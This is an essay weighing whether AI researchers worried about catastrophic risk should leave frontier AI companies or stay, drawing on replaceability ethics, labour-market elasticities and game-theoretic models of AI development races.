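# Should concerned AI researchers leave the field, or stay and try to shape it?

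## The choice, the people who face it and the ideas needed to discuss it

A concerned researcher is someone who helps develop advanced artificial intelligence and thinks it carries a serious risk of catastrophe, up to and including human extinction. Many concerned researchers work at frontier AI companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which build the most capable general AI models. Some do capabilities research, which makes AI systems more powerful. Others do safety research, which aims to make the systems behave as intended and to detect when they do not. People in AI safety have long disagreed about whether these researchers should leave or stay. The dispute is largely about whether the outcome gets better or worse if one concerned researcher leaves and everyone else continues.

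Joe Benton worked on Anthropic's safety team until late August 2026. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) described a bind that many safety researchers he knows feel they are in. If they stop, "less conscientious people take their place". If they continue, they "risk participating in enormous harm themselves". The claim about replacements is a prediction and could be wrong. The worry about taking part in harm is only partly a prediction, since someone may refuse to do a dangerous thing even when the refusal changes nothing. Benton's wording is also usefully ambiguous, because "they" could be the researchers or the companies. Both face much the same bind, though a company that stops affects the world very differently from a person who resigns.

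### What "leave or stay" runs together

The two words cover at least five choices.

A researcher can leave AI altogether, which withdraws their labour from the company without using it elsewhere in the field. They can move to outside evaluation or policy, as Benton did by joining METR, an independent organisation that assesses the risks of AI systems. They can do either safety research or capabilities research inside a frontier company. Someone who has not yet taken such a job can decide never to join. Unlike a person who leaves, they have no position to vacate, no inside knowledge and no resignation to announce.

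People who tell researchers to leave seldom mean that they should leave AI altogether. *Several promising software engineers have asked me*, a forum post that always advises against working at a frontier company, recommends METR, the evaluation group Apollo Research and policy organisations such as RAND. *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023), a guide from the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, is far more open to jobs inside these companies, but it lists much the same alternatives, along with government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute. Much of the disagreement is therefore about where to do safety work.

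The line between safety and capabilities research is disputed. The standard example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. It made models easier to control and also better as products. 80,000 Hours accept that it arguably sped up the whole field, but guess that much research of this kind still reduces risk on balance. *Several promising software engineers have asked me* is harsher, arguing that most safety work at the companies enables or excuses further scaling and leaves the hard problems alone. If that is right, doing safety research inside a company is much closer to capabilities research than its name suggests.

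Capabilities jobs vary too. 80,000 Hours thinks that building larger models with more computing power and data speeds up the arrival of transformative AI most, and that fine-tuning finished models or building applications speeds it up less.

### Why the question is live in late 2026

Some machine-learning researchers were already worried about extinction. In a 2022 survey by the research group AI Impacts, the typical respondent put a 5% chance on AI causing human extinction or something similarly severe, as Nolan reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (2026). New people voiced this worry in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon, who had worked on training models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned with a public warning, and senior people who were staying at Anthropic agreed with much of it.

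Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%. Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue what people want, and Hubinger added that Anthropic had no plan yet for doing this with superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than any human. Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic team, wrote that more senior employees are more worried, and that companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) collected similar posts from current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, though not all gave a number. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI wrote about not knowing what probability to put on literal extinction.

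That same week, OpenAI told reporters that on August 28 it had begun training a model significantly more powerful than any it had released, according to Nolan.

These figures are personal judgements that nobody can check. Other experts read the recent incidents differently. Hall, in *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight*, quotes Artem Dinaburg of the security company Trail of Bits, who regards the break-ins by AI agents so far as security incidents and considers better security practice the more attainable place to start. But a researcher who believes the 10% figure has to decide what to do now, whether or not it is right.

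### Why everyone might continue when everyone would rather stop

Marks's explanation, that companies build because they fear what their rivals would build, describes a collective-action problem. In such a problem, each party does what is best given the others' choices, but all end up worse off than if they had acted together. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) describes how this could happen among AI companies. One company cuts its spending on safety in order to move faster. Its rivals then expect to finish lower in the race, so they cut too. Each company ends up in roughly the position it would have held anyway, but with a more dangerous product.

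Their general table has two developers, A and B. A developer cooperates by keeping up an acceptable level of care and defects by letting it drop. The same table works if "cooperate" means stopping altogether. Each cell lists A's payoff first.

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | a₁, a₂ | b₁, b₂ |
| **A defects** | c₁, c₂ | d₁, d₂ |

Let p be the probability, in A's estimation, that B will cooperate. Cooperating is then the better bet for A if

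p·a₁ + (1 − p)·b₁ > p·c₁ + (1 − p)·d₁.

The two developers have a collective-action problem when the inequality fails for A, the matching one fails for B, but both prefer the top-left cell to the bottom-right one. The inequality also implies that A has more reason to cooperate if it trusts B more (a higher p), if joint restraint is worth more (a higher a₁), if being the only careful one is less bad (a higher b₁), or if defecting is worth less, whether alone (a lower c₁) or together (a lower d₁). Fines for careless developers, for instance, lower both c₁ and d₁.

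The prisoner's dilemma is the hardest version. Its name comes from a story in which a prosecutor offers each of two prisoners, held apart, a better deal for confessing whatever the other does, although both would do better if both kept silent. With developers in place of prisoners, and with numbers that show only the order of preference, it looks like this:

| | B stops | B continues |
|---|---|---|
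| **A stops** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A continues** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B stops, A gets 4 by continuing and 3 by stopping. If B continues, A gets 2 by continuing and 1 by stopping. Stopping is worse for A either way, so even trusting B to stop gives A no reason to stop, and the same holds for B. Both therefore continue and get 2 each, although they would get 3 each if both stopped.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) points out that the trap can catch players with any goals, not just greedy ones, provided that their rankings have this pattern. Two companies that both want to save the world will fall into it if each thinks its rival is the reckless one and each would rather lead than let that rival lead.

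In the stag hunt, one preference changes. Two hunters can catch a stag only if both go after it, while either can catch a hare alone. The encyclopedia's numbers, with stopping in place of hunting stag, are these:

| | B stops | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| **A stops** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **A continues** | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

Now stopping is best for A if B stops too, and continuing is best if B continues. It is an equilibrium for both to stop or for both to continue, meaning that neither side gains by changing its choice alone. If A thinks B will stop with probability p, stopping has an expected value of 4p for A and continuing is worth 3, so A should stop only if p is at least 75%. Stopping is harder to justify with more players. If everyone has to stop for stopping to be worthwhile, and five rivals each have an independent 90% chance of doing so, the chance that all five stop is only about 59%.

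The difference between the two games matters to anyone thinking of withdrawing first. In a stag hunt, a developer that openly stops gives its rival a good reason to stop too, whereas in a prisoner's dilemma played once, the rival still gains by continuing. Askell and colleagues note that anything that would solve a prisoner's dilemma would also solve a stag hunt, but not the reverse. They add that repeated dealings can make a prisoner's dilemma more like a stag hunt, because a developer that defects faces retaliation later.

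*Against racing to AGI* (2025) says that advocates of racing to artificial general intelligence tend to assume AI companies are in a prisoner's dilemma. It rejects that assumption and argues that racing makes opponents more likely to race too. Which game the companies are in may depend on how large the danger is. In the formal model in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), only racing holds at low risk, racing and restraint can both hold at middling risk, and only restraint holds at high risk. The intuition is that a lead is worth little to a company that the disaster would also destroy.

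Public statements are weak evidence of which game the companies are in. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slowing the frontier, and the heads of several rival firms voiced support. But players in both games prefer stopping together to racing together, so they could call for a slowdown in either. Stronger evidence would be a company holding back once it could verify that its rivals had done so.

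### From companies to one person

Individual researchers are not players in any of these tables. A resignation can at most make a company a little slower or a little less careful, or change what others believe about it, but it does not move the company from "continues" to "stops". Researchers may also face a collective-action problem among themselves if a company can easily replace one researcher but not several hundred.

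We can assess one person's choice by its counterfactual effect, the difference between what happens if the person acts and what would have happened otherwise. Suppose a researcher does ten units of capabilities work a year, and the company replaces them with someone who does eight. Leaving then reduces the company's output by two units. If the researcher worked on safety instead, leaving would reduce safety research by two units. The total effect also includes whatever the researcher does elsewhere, which can easily be the larger part. These numbers are invented, and the real ones are hard to get because nobody can observe what would have happened if the researcher had stayed.

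A small counterfactual effect does not settle the ethical question either. 80,000 Hours holds that if the work is harmful, there is a strong common-sense case against doing it, even if someone else would do it anyway, and this is the other half of Benton's bind.

### The main positions

The case for leaving, or for never joining, rests mostly on how AI companies change the people who work there. Elmore (2025), in *Selling out to AI companies is bad. Period. You will be corrupted*, tells anyone who expects to influence a frontier company from within that they are deluded and should quit. *Several promising software engineers have asked me* argues that the most reckless developer sets the pace, so a newcomer has no real prospect of slowing it.

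Those who favour staying or joining argue that some things can be done only from inside. Joe Carlsmith left the funder Open Philanthropy for Anthropic in November 2025 to help design the character of its Claude models. He argues, while admitting he is uncertain, that his work may do the most good there, and he is prepared to leave if that changes. *Reasons for and against working on technical AI safety* also cites the experienced colleagues and mentorship that frontier companies offer.

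80,000 Hours says the choice depends on the role, the company and the person. It thinks some safety and security jobs inside AI companies may be among the most useful anywhere, but advises against most other jobs there unless the applicant really trusts the company's leadership. It also wants anyone who takes such a job to be ready, financially and psychologically, to quit.

Much of this disagreement comes from people weighing different effects of the same decision. A departure can alter the outcome in several separate ways:

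- how much of the work a replacement then does, and how carefully;
- whether the company slows down or takes more risks, and how its rivals respond;
- what the researcher could have changed from inside, and what sort of people remain;
- what staying would have cost, in faster development, in credibility lent to the company and in the researcher's own judgement;
- whether a public resignation works as a warning;
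- what happens when many people in the same position reason the same way;
- whether researchers or companies who refuse together can achieve what one alone cannot.

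## Replacement: how much one departure takes away

When a researcher resigns, the company usually hires someone else. Its loss then depends on how good the replacement is, how soon they start and what they care about. Philosophers debated a version of this problem long before frontier AI companies existed, and their standard example is a chemist called George.

### George and the keener chemist

Bernard Williams (1973), in *Utilitarianism for and against*, imagines George, a chemist with a new doctorate, poor health, small children and no job. His wife works to support the family, and the strain is harming the children. An older chemist offers to get him a decently paid post in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. George says he cannot accept because he opposes such weapons. The older man replies that the research will continue anyway, and that the post will certainly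 go to another young chemist, who has no such scruples and will probably push the research along faster. He wants George to have the job partly because this other chemist alarms him.

Utilitarianism holds that the right act is the one with the best consequences for everyone's happiness. Williams thinks it follows obviously from this view that George should accept the job. A utilitarian would hold George as responsible for what he fails to prevent as for what he does, so if he refuses, the extra weapons research counts against him. Williams objects that each of us has a special responsibility for our own actions. George has built part of his life around opposing these weapons. If he must drop that commitment whenever another man's plans change which act has the best consequences, his actions no longer come from his own convictions. Williams calls this an attack on George's integrity, and concludes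 that the utilitarian answer is wrong in this case.

A consequentialist, who judges acts by their outcomes, can reply that George is avoiding personal involvement in wrongdoing at the expense of the people the weapons will kill. Williams expected this charge of squeamishness, and answers that it works only on someone who already sees their reluctance as an unpleasant feeling to weigh against other things. George sees his reluctance as a judgement that the work is wrong, and calling him squeamish doesn't show that the judgement is mistaken.

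That is a fair answer, but it leaves open how much the judgement should count when more is at stake. In Williams's companion case, a captain is about to have twenty captives shot and invites a visitor, Jim, to kill one of them so that the rest can go free. Williams thinks the utilitarian is probably right that Jim should do it. A concerned researcher who believes that staying lowers the risk of extinction faces stakes more like Jim's than George's. But Jim can see the captives and the gunmen, so he has better evidence of what will happen if he refuses than the researcher, who can only guess who would fill a vacancy.

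In George's story, it is also certain that there is one post, that a rival will take it if George doesn't, and that the rival is keener than George. These are factual claims about a labour market, and any of them could be false for a researcher at an AI company.

### No worse than the replacement

MacAskill's *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference* (2014) is the best-known consequentialist treatment of such jobs. His example is Sophie, a graduate who could save ten lives a week as a charity worker. If she turned the job down, the charity would hire someone slightly less effective, who might save nine. Sophie's counterfactual effect is therefore one life a week.

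MacAskill then applies the idea to harmful work, to defend people who take a well-paid but controversial job in order to give the money away. Suppose Sophie becomes an engineer at a petrochemical company and causes no more carbon emissions than the person who would otherwise have had the job. Nobody is worse off because she took it, and the people who receive her donations are better off. MacAskill is more careful about jobs that change who gets hurt. He thinks such a job can still be the better choice if the harm is an unintended side effect and the worker causes less of it than her replacement would. If she causes as much or more, the good she does has to be much larger than the harm.

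Extinction risk, like carbon emissions, falls on everyone, so a researcher who lowered it by taking a job would leave nobody worse off. The argument therefore depends on whether they would lower it. MacAskill's real-life example shows why this is hard. Oskar Schindler ran munitions factories for the Nazis, used the profits to save 1,200 Jews, and deliberately ran the factories less efficiently than someone else would have. A company, however, hires the person it expects to contribute the most. A concerned researcher who is good at capabilities research will make models more powerful faster than the runner-up would, which counts against taking the job by MacAskill's test. To pass, they would have to hold back on purpose, as Schindler did, or do enough good in some other way.

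MacAskill grants for the sake of argument that Williams is right about George's integrity, but he denies that most people are in George's position. Some have no deep commitment against the work, and others have one that rests on a mistake. For example, a campaigner may loathe petrochemical companies only because she wants to stop climate change, so working at one would not compromise her integrity if it served that aim. Friedrich Engels hated his job at the firm his father co-owned but kept it to pay for Karl Marx's research, and MacAskill thinks this showed more integrity than refusing would have.

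So a researcher has to know whether they object to the risk of a catastrophe or to building the technology themselves. Facts about replacement can be a good reason to change their mind only if their commitment is to preventing a catastrophe.

People have often used the argument more loosely than MacAskill does. 80,000 Hours, the careers organisation he co-founded, apologised in *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015) for sometimes presenting a misleadingly simple version, partly to defend potentially harmful jobs. Replacement shows only that a person's effect is smaller than it looks. If it is half as large, "50% of a lot of harm is still a lot of harm". The article adds that on most non-consequentialist theories, it is still wrong to shoot a man just before a hitman does. A further problem is how to divide responsibility for a harm that many people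 cause together.

### Counting workers

Basic economics gives a first estimate of how much replacement reduces the effect of one departure. The estimate uses elasticities, which measure how strongly a quantity responds to a price. When pay rises by 1%, the number of researchers employers want falls by e_D percent, and the number of people willing to do the work rises by e_S percent.

Now suppose that one of L researchers withdraws. Employers compete for the others, and pay rises by a small fraction, g. At the higher pay, employers want e_D·g·L fewer researchers, while e_S·g·L new people come forward. Employment falls by one person minus the newcomers, and this must equal the number of posts that employers give up:

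1 − e_S·g·L = e_D·g·L.

It follows that g·L = 1/(e_D + e_S), so the fall in employment is

e_D·g·L = e_D/(e_D + e_S).

With e_D = 0.5 and e_S = 1.5, one departure shrinks the field by 0.5/2, or a quarter of a worker. In a field of 1,000 researchers, the departure would raise pay by 0.05%. Employers would then want 0.025% fewer people, which is a quarter of a post, and newcomers would fill the other three quarters.

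When a researcher leaves, total employment stays the same only if employers want a fixed number of researchers whatever they cost, or if an unlimited number of people would do the work at current pay. Employment falls by one full worker only if nobody else is willing to take the job, or if employers refuse to pay even slightly more. Most markets lie between these extremes.

A quarter of a worker is an average. Most departures may leave the number of posts unchanged, while an occasional one leads an employer to close a post. 80,000 Hours' *What does economics tell us about replaceability?* applies the same model to people joining a field. It defends the average by arguing that if 1,000 extra workers would change the number of jobs, one extra worker has, in expectation, a thousandth of that effect. Its rough estimates run from about zero in professions with a fixed number of training places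 to between a half and one in charities, where people want the work enough to accept lower pay. It puts banking below a half because bankers can easily move to other industries.

Frontier AI companies may hire everyone who is good enough rather than fill a fixed number of posts, as Kuhn notes some firms do in *Replaceability arguments are overblown*. If such a firm loses someone, it has one person fewer. A commenter replied that as people leave a field, firms lower their standards a little over time and let others in. That seems right over several years, but it helps little in predicting the next six months.

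How much one departure takes away also depends on whether we count the staff of one company or of all the frontier companies. The supply of researchers to a single company is very elastic because it can hire from its rivals, so it can refill most posts. But if Anthropic hires a replacement from OpenAI, OpenAI has the vacancy. For all the frontier companies together, supply is much less elastic in the short run, because few people outside them can already do the work. Over a longer period, high pay draws in students and researchers from other fields. One departure therefore probably takes more from the field than from the company, and more in the first year than later. Resigning is likely to weaken one reckless company less than the formula suggests for the field as a whole.

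The numbers 0.5 and 1.5 are only illustrations. Reliable elasticities for particular occupations are rare, because to estimate them economists need an outside event that changes the supply of workers and nothing else. I would not put much weight on any exact figure for AI researchers, including a quarter.

### What a head count misses

The formula counts every researcher equally, though researchers differ enormously. In *notfnofn's Shortform*, notfnofn asked other forum users how many researchers would have to quit to halve the pace of frontier progress for a year. One person who replied estimated that the field would have to shrink about fifteenfold, assuming that people left at random and companies did not step up hiring to replace them. The middle range of the estimate ran from about sevenfold to 69-fold. In some versions of the calculation, no number of departures was enough, because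 growth in computing power kept progress going by itself. A simple power curve through the fifteenfold estimate implies that losing one random researcher in 1,000 slows progress by about 0.03%, or two or three hours in a year, before anyone replaces them.

Few people would say the same of the best researchers. Another participant guessed that each company has about 100 people who are very hard to replace, such as an engineer who wrote a system that everyone else depends on. A third thought the top researchers were 10 to 50 times as valuable as the weakest ones in good standing, and that plenty of "good enough" applicants were waiting to replace the weakest. These are informal guesses, but pay also suggests large differences in value. Brookings' *Researchers united* reports packages of $5 million or more a year for standout researchers. An employer has little reason to pay one person millions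 more than another unless it expects a comparable difference in their work.

Delay matters even when the replacement is just as good. Suppose a company takes four months to fill a post, and the new researcher works at half speed for the next six. The company loses seven months of work. That loss happens only once, whereas a gap in skill lasts as long as the replacement holds the job.

The replacement also leaves a job behind, whoever fills that job leaves another, and so on. In *Which ethical careers make a difference?*, Todd (2012) calls this the Iteration Effect. Where the replacements come from can matter more than who takes the original post. If the new researcher used to build advertising software, the frontier AI workforce ends up almost as large as before. If a company fills a safety post by hiring from METR, outside evaluation loses someone, and the researcher who resigned may have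 weakened work they wanted to support.

A replacement may also have different values, which is the difference that matters in George's story. In a capabilities job with a fixed target, a worried engineer and an unworried one may produce much the same model. Their values make a difference where the job leaves room for judgement, such as whether to report a troubling result or delay a launch. In safety jobs, the replacement is likely to be worried too, since people who don't care about the risk have less reason to apply. Benton's fear that "less conscientious people" will take over is therefore more plausible for senior posts with real discretion than for ordinary safety team jobs.

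### "Better me than the alternative"

In his forum post *So You Want to Work at a Frontier AI Lab* (2025), Joe Rogero advises against ever taking such a job. He rejects the argument that researchers should take the job because someone will do it anyway and they care more about safety than that person would. Companies make much the same argument about themselves. Rogero thinks researchers who argue this way assume that they will not speed up capabilities more than their replacement would, that they will noticeably improve safety, and that they could not do more good outside the company, for instance in policy.

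Rogero accepts that the assumption about speed may be true, but would not want humanity's future to depend on "my not being too good at my job". The worry is sound for capabilities jobs, because companies try to hire the strongest candidate. But the argument can hold despite a small speed-up if the researcher improves safety enough to outweigh it.

Rogero doubts that they would, since commercial pressure shapes safety research and one more person is unlikely to change the odds much. A commenter objected that raising the chance of aligning superintelligence from 20% to 20.01% would be an incredible achievement for one person. Another asked what harm the same work might do. If the company has a 20% chance of solving the problem, outside researchers have an 80% chance given enough time, and success by either group is enough, then the chance that both fail is 0.8 × 0.2, or 16%. Raising the company's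 odds by 0.01 percentage points lowers this by 0.002 points. But if the work also speeds up the company, and this lowers the outsiders' chance by more than 0.0025 points, the overall odds get worse. The reply was that no realistic speed-up would lower the outsiders' chance that much.

Both sides left out the runner-up, who would have taken the job if the researcher hadn't. If the researcher raises the company's odds by 0.01 points and the runner-up would have raised them by 0.008, the researcher adds only 0.002, and a much smaller speed-up would be enough to cancel that gain. The runner-up would also have caused some of the speed-up, so that share has to be subtracted too.

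Another commenter argued that outside safety research is wasted unless someone inside a company applies it. Rogero answered that capabilities staff could apply good published work themselves. If Rogero is wrong, companies do need some safety researchers, but that gives a particular person a reason to be one only if the company would otherwise struggle to fill the post.

Rogero's argument about alternatives is stronger. A researcher can be better than their replacement and still do more good elsewhere. Outside jobs have runners-up too, but a small organisation with unusual requirements may find nobody else suitable. 80,000 Hours makes this point about GiveWell, a charity evaluator, and estimates that someone who joins it adds close to one full person's work. If METR or a policy group is equally short of qualified people, a researcher who moves there adds nearly that much, while the company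 loses only part of a person's work.

In most capabilities jobs, a more skilled researcher speeds up progress, so "better me than the alternative" is a poor reason to take or keep one. It is a better reason to work in a safety job that the company would otherwise fill badly or leave empty.

### When AI does more of the research

So far, a departing researcher's replacement has been another person, but AI systems now do a growing part of the work. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the abilities this work needs are improving rapidly in public models and becoming harder to measure.

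AI is also speeding up the companies' own research. METR spent 11 weeks reviewing internal data and interviewing staff for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Lorica's summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR found that Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance. Estimates range from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how one analyses the benchmarks. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check much of the reasoning.

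Leaving matters less for a researcher whose work AI can do. It also means that the fall in employment given by the elasticity formula no longer implies a similar fall in output. If a company can use AI agents in place of people, its demand for people becomes more elastic, and a departure reduces human employment by closer to one full worker. But the research barely slows, because the agents take over the work.

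The people who direct the agents could become harder to replace, at least for a time. If agents double what a researcher gets done, an employer loses twice as much work for each month the post is vacant, unless colleagues can take over the agents. Judgement about which experiments to run may also become more valuable. In Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?*, most of the researchers interviewed named the time it takes to run experiments as the main limit on faster progress. A person who avoids useless experiments is very valuable when computing power is scarce and labour is cheap.

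Models are improving so quickly that senior researchers cannot count on their judgement to keep them irreplaceable for long. The timing is uncertain, though. As Lorica points out, much of METR's evidence from Anthropic comes from tasks with clear answers, and the question of which experiments are worth running seldom has one.

Timing therefore matters to anyone who plans to stay for now and resign if things get worse. *AI safety has 12 months left* argues that a threat to leave works only if the company has no other way to solve the problem the departure would cause, and guesses that safety researchers will remain scarce for another 12 to 18 months. One reply held that the companies mainly fear losing their star capabilities researchers, so the balance will shift only when AI can replace those people. The post offers little evidence for its dates. But METR found no obvious bottleneck that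 would stop research from accelerating further, and *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) says that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve their own successors, less than a year away. If that is roughly right, most researchers who wait a year to resign will take much less research capacity with them than if they resigned now.

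## What race models say when a careful competitor withdraws

If enough researchers leave a careful company, or its leaders decide to stop, it falls behind or drops out of the race. Its rivals then face less competition and may behave differently. Game theorists have built several models of AI races, mostly with companies or teams as the players. In these models, a careful competitor's exit sometimes lowers the risk of catastrophe and sometimes raises it. The result depends largely on whether each extra developer adds danger, and on whether the remaining developers were careless only because they were in a hurry.

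### Separate risks and a shared risk

Suppose two developers each build a system with a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, and the systems could go wrong for unrelated reasons. The chance that both are harmless is 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%, so the overall risk is 19%. If one developer stops, the overall risk falls to 10%.

Now suppose that both developers use the same training method, and there is a 10% chance that this method always leads to a catastrophe. This shared risk is 10% whether one developer proceeds or both do, so one developer's withdrawal does not reduce it.

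Real risks are probably partly shared and partly separate. Two companies might use the same flawed method, and each might also lose control of a system through its own carelessness. If about half of each company's 10% risk is shared, their combined risk is about 15%, and one withdrawal removes 5 points. A single exit also lowers the total risk less when there are more developers. Five developers with separate 10% risks produce a total risk of 41%, and four produce 34%.

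Conitzer's *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026) shows that this difference also determines which game the developers are playing. In its model, two players each decide whether to press a button that starts recursive self-improvement. Pressing gives a benefit of 1 to only the player who presses, but causes expected damage r to both.

If the risks are separate, the damage adds up, and two presses cost each player 2r. Pressing changes a player's own payoff by 1 − r whatever the other does, so a selfish player presses whenever r is below 1. But if both press, each ends up with 1 − 2r, which is worse than nothing once r is above 1/2. Between those values the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Conitzer's example sets r at 3/4:

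| | B holds back | B presses |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 0, 0 | −3/4, 1/4 |
| **A presses** | 1/4, −3/4 | −1/2, −1/2 |

If both players are pressing and A withdraws, A loses 1/4 and B gains 3/4. The expected loss halves for people outside the game, who suffer the damage but get none of the benefit. With r at 1/4, both players are better off if both press than if neither does. With r at 3/2, neither would press, because the button hurts even the player who presses it.

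Under a shared risk, two presses do no more damage than one. With r again at 3/2, the table becomes a stag hunt:

| | B holds back | B presses |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 0, 0 | −3/2, −1/2 |
| **A presses** | −1/2, −3/2 | −1/2, −1/2 |

If B is going to press anyway, A loses 1 by holding back and makes nobody safer. A suffers the same damage either way, so the size of the damage doesn't affect A's decision. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) extends this result to the whole race for artificial general intelligence.

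Conitzer compares this to two neighbours who share a house that may be extremely flammable. Both like candles, and if the house is flammable, one candle will burn all of it down. Someone whose neighbour already has candles burning might as well light some too. This outcome is odd, because neither would light a candle if they lived there alone. Conitzer's best explanation is habit. The neighbours got used to small candles, and now the shops sell only big ones. AI companies may similarly be continuing with self-improvement because they always pushed ahead with weaker systems.

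When the risk is shared, "they will do it anyway" is a sound reason for a selfish company to join the race, but it gives someone who cares only about avoiding the catastrophe no reason to join or to stay out. To argue that a careful company's exit makes things worse, one must also assume that developers differ in how careful they are and that it matters who wins the race.

### When the winner's care decides

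Suppose two developers are racing, and only the first to finish can cause a catastrophe. The careful developer has a 10% chance of causing one if it wins, the careless developer has a 30% chance, and each is equally likely to win. The overall risk is the average, 20%. If the careful developer withdraws, the careless one is sure to win and the risk rises to 30%.

That assumes the careless developer carries on as before. Without a close competitor, it could spend longer on testing. If it brings its own risk below 20%, the withdrawal has made everyone safer. That would mean cutting its original risk by more than a third, which is a lot to hope for but not absurd if most of that risk came from rushing. Anthropic's strategy of competing at the frontier to make it safer is partly a bet that rivals would not slow down this much if it withdrew.

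The same arithmetic applies to one researcher. If a resignation lowers the careful company's chance of winning from 50% to 49.9%, the overall risk rises by 0.02 percentage points. Cutting the careless company's own risk from 30% to 29.96% would cancel that increase. If the researcher leaves the careless company instead, and its chance of winning falls by the same amount, the overall risk falls by 0.02 points, so which company someone leaves may matter more than whether they resign.

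### How competition makes developers careless

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) is the classic account of how much carelessness competition causes. Each of n teams has a random capability c between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest c − s builds the AI first. A disaster then follows with probability 1 − s, where s is the winner's safety level.

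A team's payoff is 1 if it wins without a disaster, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team wins safely, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's safe win is as bad as a disaster.

Consider first a race in which no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth s·e, so the expected gain is ε·s·e/μ. The team would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in that case it now runs an extra risk of ε, so the expected cost is ε/n. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost, which gives

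s = μ/(e·n),

or complete safety if that number is 1 or more. More teams and more enmity both lower s. A high μ raises it, because skill then decides the race and a team gains little by skimping.

Armstrong and colleagues also solve the model for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With μ at 1, their formulas give these risks of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | No team knows any capability | Each knows only its own | All know everyone's |
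|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Fewer teams mean less risk in every column. The pattern reverses when teams know only their own capability and μ is high. Only weak teams then take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams. With μ at 4 and enmity at 0.5, the risk is about 4.0% with five teams and 4.7% with two.

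When all capabilities are public, it matters a lot which team withdraws. The strongest team always wins, and its safety level is its lead over the second team divided by e. If it took more precautions, the second team would gain by cutting its own safety to overtake it. If its lead is at least e, the strongest team takes full precautions.

Suppose three teams have capabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.5, and enmity is 1. The leader is 0.3 ahead, so its safety level is 0.3 and the risk is 70%. If the leader withdraws, the new leader is only 0.1 ahead and the risk rises to 90%. If the second team withdraws, the lead grows to 0.4 and the risk falls to 60%. If the weakest team withdraws, the risk stays at 70%. If a researcher's departure lowers the leader's capability by 0.01, the risk rises by one percentage point, and if it lowers the second team's capability by the same amount, the risk falls by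 one point.

These results depend heavily on the assumption that all the teams want equally to avoid a disaster and differ only in skill. A team with no rivals would therefore take full precautions, since it has no reason to hurry. In this model, the risk from the careless developer in the earlier example would drop from 30% to zero as soon as the careful one left. But a company may be careless because its leaders think the danger is imaginary, and those leaders would not become careful just because a rival had gone. Anyone considering withdrawal has to judge how much of a rival's carelessness comes from hurry and how much from disbelief, and the model can't be used to work that out.

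Companies can also reduce the pressure without leaving. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds an agreement among all the teams that the winner will give part of its profits to good causes. Losing then matters less, which has the same effect as lower enmity. If the winner gives away half, and teams consider those donations 40% as bad as a disaster, enmity falls from 1 to 0.625. A team that leads by 0.3 then raises its safety level from 0.3 to 0.48. The agreement requires every competitor to sign and to trust the others to pay.

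### Safe and unsafe play over many rounds

In *Racing to the Precipice*, each team chooses once. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) spreads the race over many rounds, in which each developer plays SAFE or UNSAFE. A SAFE developer pays for precautions and moves at speed 1. An UNSAFE one pays nothing and moves at a higher speed, s. The developers divide a small benefit each round in proportion to their speed, and whoever finishes first takes a large prize. An UNSAFE developer may also suffer a setback that wipes out everything it has earned, with probability p if it plays UNSAFE throughout.

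In this evolutionary model, players tend to copy others who earn more rather than work out the best strategy. A strategy survives if it does well enough for others to copy it.

When the prize is close and very large, the small benefits hardly matter. Two SAFE developers can expect half the prize each. Two UNSAFE developers also split the prize evenly, but they get it s times as fast and keep it with only probability 1 − p. Universal safety is therefore better for everyone if s(1 − p) < 1, or p > 1 − 1/s. If cutting corners makes a developer 1.5 times as fast, p has to be above one third.

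A SAFE developer loses the race to an UNSAFE one and gets almost nothing, while the UNSAFE one takes the whole prize if it avoids a setback. If developers meet both kinds equally often, SAFE earns more only when the risk of a setback, p, exceeds 1 − 1/(3s), which is 78% when s = 1.5. Between 33% and 78%, everyone would be better off if all played SAFE, but UNSAFE still spreads. Han and colleagues find the same limits when a setback also hurts the other developers. When the prize is distant, safe strategies generally win because the steady benefits count for more. A researcher who expects powerful AI soon therefore has reason to expect that caution will be harder to sustain.

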